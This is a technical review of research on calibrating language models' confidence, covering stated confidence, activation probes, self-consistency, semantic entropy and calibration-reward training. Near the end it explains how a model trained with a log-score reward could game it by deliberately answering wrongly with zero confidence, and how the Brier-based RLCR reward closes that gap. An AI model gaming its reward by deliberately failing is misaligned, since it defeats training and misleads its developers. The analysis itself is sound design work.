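Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that more reasoning worsened calibration. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels and asked models to restore them. Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate and more overconfident as they raised its limit on reasoning tokens. The result was similar when the model judged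 the strength of the evidence that various substances cause cancer.

Lacombe and colleagues use "calibration" in an unusual sense. Their models estimated how confident experts were in a statement, not how likely the models' own answers were to be right. A model could therefore be very poor at predicting the IPCC's labels and still accurately estimate how likely its predictions were to be right. The experiment shows that longer reasoning can make a model overrate the evidence for a claim. Longer reasoning may well also make a model overconfident in its own answers, but the researchers did not test that.

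They also report that access to web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and conclude that information matters more than reasoning. The IPCC reports are public and print the label directly after each statement, so the model may have looked up some of the answers.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues argue the opposite in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), and the LifeEval results seem to support them. That comparison is rough, though, because the models differ in much besides reasoning and the labels "chat" and "reasoning" are unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues count as a chat model, solved 97% of the logic puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 4, which they count as a reasoning model, solved 45%.

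DeepSeek's two models make a closer comparison because they share a base model. On the logic puzzles, R1, the reasoning model, had an ECE of 0.05, against 0.32 for V3. R1 was more confident than V3 (nearly 100% against 64%), but the difference in accuracy was larger (95% against 35%). On yes-or-no trivia, where reasoning added less than two percentage points of accuracy, R1's ECE was 0.11 and V3's was 0.10. In this pair, reasoning seems to have improved calibration mostly by making confident answers correct. That benefit would disappear on questions that more thought can't solve, such as those about obscure facts.

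### Commitment and correctness

The prompts ask for the probability that an answer is correct, but the number the model gives may reflect something else. Kim and Kang tested this by placing an answer of their choice after the question and letting the model write only the probability. Answers that belonged to a different question got 0.18 on average, so the models did react to the answer. But a correct answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer got more. The difference between two correct forms of the same answer was larger on TriviaQA, where the models gave 0.114 more to the form they would normally have used.

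Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that the confidence number a model states mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would receive it, or abstained, so that the user would read "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence predicted the decision to commit and how well it predicted whether the answer was correct.

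Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Kumaran also read token probabilities from the option letters and corrected them by temperature scaling. These predicted the decision and correctness about equally well. In the four models that did not reason first, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

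The gap for stated confidence also appeared in the four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. In these models, token probabilities no longer had an advantage, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness partly because of how the model decides to abstain. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 0.6, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however well it tracked correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for and tested the remainder. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 when the model chose its confidence from a labelled scale. It predicted correctness no better than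 chance, with a median of 0.49.

It is less certain whether that something should be called "commitment". A model could misjudge how likely its answer is to be correct, and that error could affect both the number it states and its later choice, which would produce the same leftover signal. Similarly, a person's belief that it will rain predicts whether they take an umbrella better than it predicts the rain, but it is still a belief about rain. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness is still a kind of confidence, and that stated confidence carries some information about correctness.

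On either account, a developer who sees a model withhold the answers it gave low confidence learns that the model acts consistently with its stated confidence. The developer still needs labelled questions to measure how often the confident answers are right.

### Where the number comes from inside the network

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might assess its confidence while answering and retrieve that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They focused on the activations at the line break right after the answer. These activations cannot depend on the request for confidence, which comes later in the prompt, because a language model processes text from left to right.

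In one experiment, researchers copied the model's activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had a much smaller effect, as did copying at the token after the line break.

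The researchers also blocked the model's access to earlier parts of the text at the position where it writes its confidence. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed the stated number in up to 21% of cases. Blocking access to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, the same as blocking access to an irrelevant token. These results suggest that the model assesses its answer as soon as it has written it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. Most of the stated numbers stayed the same when the line break was blocked, so the model must also use other routes, and the researchers describe retrieval as the main mechanism but not the only one.

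The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. The stored assessment is therefore not a copy of the token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

Kumaran's commit-or-abstain study examined the same position in the newer Gemma 4 31B to find out what the model assesses there. A probe on the activations after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining, predicted whether it would later commit with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran then took a pattern associated with low stated confidence, removed whatever it shared with low token probability, and added the rest to the activations. The model abstained more often, so the pattern helps cause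 the decision as well as predict it.

### The case that useful information goes unexpressed

Miao and Ungar, in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's activations contain good information about its accuracy, but that the model fails to use it when it states its confidence as a number. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one probe to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but they relied on almost entirely unrelated patterns of activation.

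The researchers then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated number. For each question, the probe estimated the chance that the model would answer correctly, and they adjusted the activations until the model stated roughly that figure. On mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5 7B. The improvement shows that the activations contain usable information, but not that the model could have used it unaided, because the corrected number is essentially the estimate of a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong.

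Miao and Ungar's prompt also differs from the usual one. It asks how confident the model is that it can solve a problem and tells it not to solve it, so the number describes the model's ability and not a particular answer. In a variant, the model states its confidence and solves the problem in the same reply. The activation patterns for high confidence and high accuracy then pointed in opposite directions, which the researchers call "reasoning contamination". But the variant asks for the number before the solution, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model reasons first and rates its answer afterwards.

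*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study by Yuan and colleagues in which a simple probe on the model's activations predicted whether an answer was correct, while the model's written confidence gave almost no information about correctness.

The disagreement is mostly about how much information about correctness the model has but doesn't express. In Gemma 4, the probe for correctness did about as well as the model's two forms of stated confidence and its token probabilities combined, so the activations had little to add. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found even less. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token probability.

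The choice of task may explain much of the difference. Miao and Ungar's mathematics problems range from easy to very hard, and a probe can do well on them by detecting the kinds of problem a model often fails. The Gemma 4 probe was used to assess individual answers to obscure factual questions, which vary less in difficulty and whose wording is less useful for predicting whether the model will answer correctly. Miao and Ungar also note that their findings may not hold for larger models.

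Training offers another way to look for information that a model has but doesn't express. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), Llama 3 8B at first gave high confidence to its correct answers and to many wrong ones. After training to state calibrated confidence, it gave low confidence to many of the wrong answers instead of lowering every number equally, and its average log score fell from 4.99 to 0.50. We would expect this result if the model already had the information and learned to express it, but training on marked answers could also have taught it something new about where it tends to go wrong.

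## Agreement among repeated answers

A developer who can see only a model's text can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it has not. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. This method needs no logits or labelled examples, but each extra answer takes about as much computation as the first.

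### Self-consistency

Self-consistency turns agreement into a number in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, usually with step-by-step reasoning before each.
2. Set the reasoning aside and group the equivalent answers.
3. Return the answer of the largest group, with that group's share of the samples as its confidence.

If seven of ten sampled answers are "Olympia", two are "Corinth" and one is "Athens", the confidence in "Olympia" is 0.7.

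Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method to raise accuracy. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and kept the most common answer, regardless of what share of the samples gave it. On GSM8K this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%. The paper's conclusion mentions uncertainty estimates as a further use, and other researchers later adopted the share as a measure of confidence.

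Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by its length-normalized token probability. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 74.1%, because PaLM assigned almost the same probability to its right and wrong solutions.

With few samples, the share that give the most common answer tends to overstate agreement. If a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, the more common one averages 62% of ten samples and 54% of a hundred. To avoid this bias, a developer can pick one answer first and count how many further samples match it.

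### Semantic entropy

Self-consistency ignores how the answers outside the largest group are divided. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed, takes every group into account:

semantic entropy = −sum of P(meaning) × ln P(meaning) over all meanings

Ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, as in the earlier Zeus example, have an entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A split of 7 and 3 gives 0.61, and a split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 gives 0.94, although self-consistency is 0.7 in all three cases.

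Grouping answers by meaning can lower the entropy substantially. If the seven "Olympia" answers came in three wordings, used four times, twice and once, the entropy would be 1.47 over wordings but 0.80 over meanings.

Kuhn and colleagues calculate the probability of each meaning by adding up the token probabilities of the answers in its group. The example instead uses each group's share of the samples, which works without token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues used this version in *Nature* in 2024.

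In the 2023 tests, a base model with 30 billion parameters gave ten answers to each question. On TriviaQA, the ten answers had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings had one of 0.79. On CoQA, where the answer is in an accompanying passage, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66.

Methods based on agreement among repeated answers still do well. In a 2026 comparison of 21 methods, Ou and colleagues got the best overall results from two that measure the similarity between every pair of sampled answers instead of sorting the answers into groups.

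### Deciding whether two answers agree

Software can compare numbers and option letters directly. For free text, Kuhn and colleagues use a small language model trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and they count two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. They include the question in the comparison because "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" They checked the model's judgements against 300 hand-labelled answers and found 92.7% correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

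Matching errors can raise or lower confidence. If the small model fails to match three of the seven "Olympia" answers with the other four, self-consistency drops from 0.7 to 0.4. If it wrongly merges "Corinth" with "Olympia", self-consistency rises to 0.9. The test also separates answers that differ only in precision, such as "1934" and "the mid-1930s", because "1934" implies "the mid-1930s" but not the reverse.

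To save time, the software compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The small model's judgements do not always follow that rule, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

### Why agreement might indicate correctness

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several ways to reach its one correct answer, while mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. Separate attempts should therefore agree on the correct answer more often than on any particular wrong one.

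Agreement among repeated answers is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among ten people working alone, because all the samples come from one network and share whatever it has learned wrongly. More samples only give a more precise estimate of the probability that the network assigns to each meaning. Self-consistency is therefore calibrated only if those probabilities are, and post-training often makes them too high.

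*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) directly tests the claim that wrong answers scatter. It draws eight answers to each problem and measures how often two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are the same, three of the six pairs match, so the rate is 0.5.

The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the network. The table gives results for the benchmarks GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and AIME (competition mathematics). The second column shows what the result would be if wrong answers were spread evenly over all the possibilities.

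| Benchmark | Even spread | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 4 options | 0.33 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.74–0.77 |
| MMLU-Pro, 10 options | 0.11 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.75–0.77 |
| AIME, whole numbers up to 999 | 0.001 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.19–0.26 |

Wrong answers vary far less than the argument requires, especially on multiple-choice questions, where one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Reasoning made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. But the remaining wrong answers coincided more often in all ten model-benchmark comparisons, which made them harder to detect from disagreement.

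Agreement is still informative. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. Agreement among 100 answers had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.64 for stated confidence. The ECE of agreement was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions, where a model that lacks a fact can't work it out.

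### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and gives that answer all ten times it is asked. Its self-consistency is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, the same scores it would get for repeating a correct answer. In Tian and colleagues' tests, agreement among ChatGPT's answers was much worse calibrated on TruthfulQA, which targets such misconceptions, than on TriviaQA.

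Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as it. They counted these errors in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

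The researchers then tested whether semantic entropy could tell wrong answers from right ones. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 when the wrong answers varied and 0.36–0.54 when they were self-consistent. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition, since errors chosen for perfect agreement can't disagree more than correct answers do. Other methods also got worse, which is more informative. The AUROC of P(True), which does not depend on agreement, fell from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75.

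*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measures how often repeated answers agree strongly but are wrong. The first test used 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025. A later, smaller test used ten answers to each of 48 questions from newer Claude models. The table compares the error rate of the most common answer on all GPQA Diamond questions with the rate on those where at least 80% of the samples agreed.

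| Model | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |

Strong agreement was almost useless as a filter for GPT-4.1, whose answers reached 80% agreement on 77% of questions. It helped considerably more with Sonnet 4.6. In both families, the larger model's answers were more consistent than the mid-sized model's but no more accurate.

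The GPT-4.1 figure probably overstates the problem for self-consistency as Wang and colleagues designed it, because these prompts did not ask for reasoning. Sampling a bare option letter 50 times mostly recovers its token probability. Ding also notes that some of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabeled, and that the students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model version. A rerun with a recorded version again found more agreement in GPT-4.1 than in the mini model, although the two were equally accurate.

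A second model can catch some repeated errors, but the evidence on how many is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as would be expected from their preferences for certain letters. Part of the difference is due to Ding's multiple-choice format, because two models that are both wrong are more likely to give the same answer when there are only three wrong options.

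### The effect of sampling temperature

The amount of agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which the developer chooses. Suppose three one-word answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. The first answer's probability rises to 0.91 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.52 at a temperature of 2. With enough samples, self-consistency would approach these figures, even though the model and the question stayed the same.

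In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures. Average agreement fell from 65.9% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30.1% at 2.0. Accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of 1.6, then dropped to 32.8% at 2.0, where 8% of the replies had no readable answer.

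Agreement, used as a measure of confidence, would have exceeded accuracy by about 29 percentage points at the lowest temperature and fallen slightly below it at the highest. These gaps are approximate because the accuracy figures cover all the sampled answers, not just the most common answer to each question. The model's stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout.

A self-consistency of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning as a probability, and a developer who corrects it has to refit the correction after changing the temperature. Temperature also affects ranking. If it is too low, nearly all the answers are the same, and if it is too high, the model makes mistakes on questions it could have answered. Kuhn and colleagues got the best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5.

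### The cost of repeated answers

The number of samples needed depends on their purpose. Wang and colleagues got most of the gain in accuracy from five or ten samples, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough to rank answers. Estimating a probability precisely takes more: if the true agreement rate is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of 0.14 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. A reasoning model can generate more than a thousand tokens for each sample. Comparing the meanings of answers adds little computation. Zollo and colleagues reported that one comparison takes 3% or less of the computation needed to generate an answer.

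Stopping once the answers agree reduces the number of samples needed. Ding simulated this on the stored answers and needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. Early stopping works even where agreement is a poor predictor of correctness, because it only requires predicting which answer would win the full vote.

Other methods give more weight to the samples in which the model is more confident. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites one, CISC, that needed fewer samples than plain voting. Althoubi found no benefit from weighting when the number of samples was fixed at eight. Seven weighting methods, each tested on eight models and five benchmarks, never beat a plain majority vote by more than chance could explain, and they chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

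### Binary agreement

Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), moves the repeated sampling to a preparation stage and needs no labelled answers. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. For each of a few hundred questions, generate an answer and compute its length-normalized token probability.
2. Generate a second answer and record 1 if it agrees with the first, or 0 if it doesn't.
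3. Use isotonic regression to fit the rate of agreement to the token probability.
4. For each new question, generate one answer, compute its token probability and look up the fitted rate.

A single comparison reveals little about one question, since two answers can agree or differ by luck. But the probability that the second answer agrees equals the self-consistency of the first, so random variation averages out over many questions. For example, if 100 answers have a token probability near 0.95 and the second answer agrees with 72 of them, BASC assigns a confidence of 0.72 to new answers with a token probability near 0.95.

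A second version replaces the token probability with a score from a small model trained to predict agreement from activations. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and question set, with 400 questions for preparation.

| Confidence | Labels needed | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | No | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | No | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
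| BASC, token probability | No | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
| BASC, learned score | No | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | No | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |
| Learned score, fitted to correctness | Yes | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |

BASC has a lower ECE than the agreement it imitates, but much worse discrimination. This is probably because it averages over many questions and so gives fewer extreme values. Like the constant predictor, it is better calibrated partly because its scores carry less information about each answer. Agreement itself is still the better choice for a developer who wants to find wrong answers and has the compute to sample repeatedly.

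BaseCal, the other label-free method described earlier, scores answers with the base model. Zollo and colleagues found that this approach failed on reasoning models. For Qwen3 8B, the base model's probability for the whole response had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.81 for agreement.

The researchers also fitted BASC on one kind of question and tested it on another. To test transfer across languages, they fitted it on mathematics problems in some of eight languages and tested it on problems in others. They also tested transfer between two mathematics benchmarks and among three sets of factual questions. The table gives ECE.

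| Change | Token probability | BASC, token probability | BASC, learned score | Agreement among 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics benchmark | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Factual question set | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

The simpler version of BASC made calibration worse when the mathematics benchmark changed, because the same token probability corresponded to a different rate of agreement on the new problems. The learned score did better in all three tests, though on mathematics it barely improved on the uncorrected token probability. Agreement among 100 answers involves no fitting, so there is no correction to become outdated when the questions change.

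Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC's confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of preparation questions grows, provided that later questions come from the same source. With 400 questions the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Leaving out an unspecified constant, the bound on the calibration error is about 0.9. It also covers only agreement. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be as large as two gaps added together:

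|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|

Using more preparation questions shrinks the first term on the right but not the second, which is large when a model repeats its mistakes. A developer needs labelled answers to measure the second term.

### Variation with a fixed prompt

Self-consistency, semantic entropy and BASC all compare repeated answers to the same prompt. Only the random choice of tokens varies, so agreement shows how stable an answer is under resampling, not under a change in the question. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because a question may have several valid answers.

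The word "self-consistency" can hide this limit. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it more broadly to mean that a model's answers to different but related prompts should fit together, for example when a user rewords a question or reveals an opinion. Ou and colleagues keep the two meanings apart by classifying uncertainty from the input separately from uncertainty that arises during generation. Some of the methods they list both vary the prompt and resample answers, but semantic entropy only resamples.

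Ding tested how much the prompt matters by shuffling the answer options of 48 GPQA Diamond questions and drawing 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in all three orders (the original and two random ones) on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%.

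## Training models to predict their own correctness

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, and checking whether they agree doesn't reveal mistakes that the model makes every time. A developer who has questions with known answers can instead train an estimator to predict the chance that the model is right. The estimator can be a probe on the model's activations. It can also be the model itself, trained either on examples labelled with the right confidence or by reinforcement learning with a reward for calibration.

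### Probes on internal activations

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained Anthropic's models to estimate P(IK) ("probability that I know") from the question alone. P(IK) is the chance that an answer sampled from the model will be right, whereas P(True) concerns one proposed answer. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". The log loss on those 30 copies is lowest when the output is 20/30, or about 0.67. They added an output layer to produce the estimate and trained the whole network along with it, so P(IK) combines a probe with fine-tuning.

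The table gives results for the largest model, trained either on TriviaQA alone or on the first four tasks together.

| Test questions | TriviaQA only: AUROC | TriviaQA only: Brier | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
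| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK), the model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, was well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly too low on other tasks. It was better at separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't on arithmetic than on trivia, but its Brier score was worse on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it was low for almost every question. Training on more tasks improved the predictions on every task, even GSM8K, which neither version had trained on. On GSM8K, the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

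To test whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for any model, the researchers compared two models of equal size trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. P(IK) averaged 0.46 to 0.48 for the model that was right and 0.41 for the one that was wrong. The estimate therefore depends partly on the model, but the difference is small given that one model was right and the other wrong on every question.

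SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trains a separate classifier on a language model's activations, leaving the model unchanged. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small network with three hidden layers that labels statements true or false. Azaria and Mitchell tried activations from five different layers of two models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the classifier on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) uses the classifier's output as the confidence in a model's answer. This assumes that what the classifier learned from prepared statements also applies to text the model writes.

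Probes often fail on material unlike their training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". In layers 4 to 10, probes that were almost perfect on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, so they ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if a probe detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together and ignored the "not". Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

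*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that linear probes trained on one task generally failed on others, with some exceptions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on other true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. Varied training data thus helps, as it did for P(IK), but the probe may still fail on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still described transfer between datasets as a challenge.

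### Fine-tuning on confidence targets

Fine-tuning on confidence alone can damage a model's answers. Calibration-Tuning, a 2024 method, trains a model to predict whether its answer is correct and penalizes it for drifting from its original outputs. Another precaution is to train only a set of added weights, which can be removed later.

The training data also needs enough examples of low confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one response the confidence that would otherwise be estimated from ten sampled answers. For each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, Cacioli counted how many of ten sampled answers were right and converted the count into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong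 answers.

The experiment failed. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered plan called for stopping. The filter had removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%. Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model could fit them by outputting 95% every time.

Cacioli then removed the filter, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. Training on the same targets in shuffled order gave 0.501, so the improvement came from matching targets to questions. Cacioli labels this result exploratory because the change came after the failure. The model also learned to output only two confidence levels. It gave 5% confidence on about half the questions and was right on 22.3% of them, and it gave 95% on the other half and was right on 77.1%. Those figures imply an ECE of about 0.18.

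Accuracy fell by about 7.5 percentage points with or without the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data were probably not the cause. A linear probe on the original model's middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.837 without changing any answers.

The word "self-consistency" is also misleading here, because the targets count correct answers rather than matching ones and so require reference answers. The ten-answer count had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions because it used those reference answers. Cacioli concludes that the single response lost about a quarter of the available discrimination, but that figure compares the response with a signal that already used the reference answers.

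*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between sampled answers to reduce the need for correctness labels. Its method, EliCal, first trains added weights and an output layer to predict how often 20 sampled answers match the model's main answer. This step needs no reference answers, so the researchers could use more than 560,000 questions. They then continued training on 1,000 questions with known answers. The result was about 98% as good as training with correctness labels for all the questions. EliCal also did better on MMLU, which was not in the training data, than a model trained on correctness labels alone.

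### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence has no effect on this reward, so a model has no reason to state it accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong and states a confidence c. Its reward is

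reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², which equals 2c − c², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The term (c − p)² is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 for a stated confidence of 0.6 and 0.20 for a stated confidence of 1. An answer with p = 0.3 has an expected reward of at most 0.09.

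Without the z at the start of the reward, a model could avoid all penalties by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is correct, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but zero at p = 0.

With the log score, a model could still gain by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence, even if the reward included the correctness term z. A model that has a 0.6 chance of being correct and reports that probability would receive an average reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the 0 it could get from a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that no fixed bonus for correct answers prevents this with the log score, because its penalty has no upper limit. A bonus of 1 is enough with the Brier score because its penalty never exceeds 1.

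### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

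| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary reward, second model as classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
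| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary training on HotpotQA and had the lowest calibration error on both kinds of test. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only to 0.34, while RLCR without that discussion had an ECE of 0.09.

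However, the ordinary model is a weak baseline. Its ECE equals its error rate on both tests, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 100%. On HotpotQA, its Brier score was 0.37, while RLCR's was 0.21. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.62, RLCR's accuracy, would produce a score of about 0.24. Most of the improvement in Brier score therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

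Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error often remains high on new tasks. On those tasks, the model's confidences in incompatible answers to the same question also sometimes added up to more than 1.

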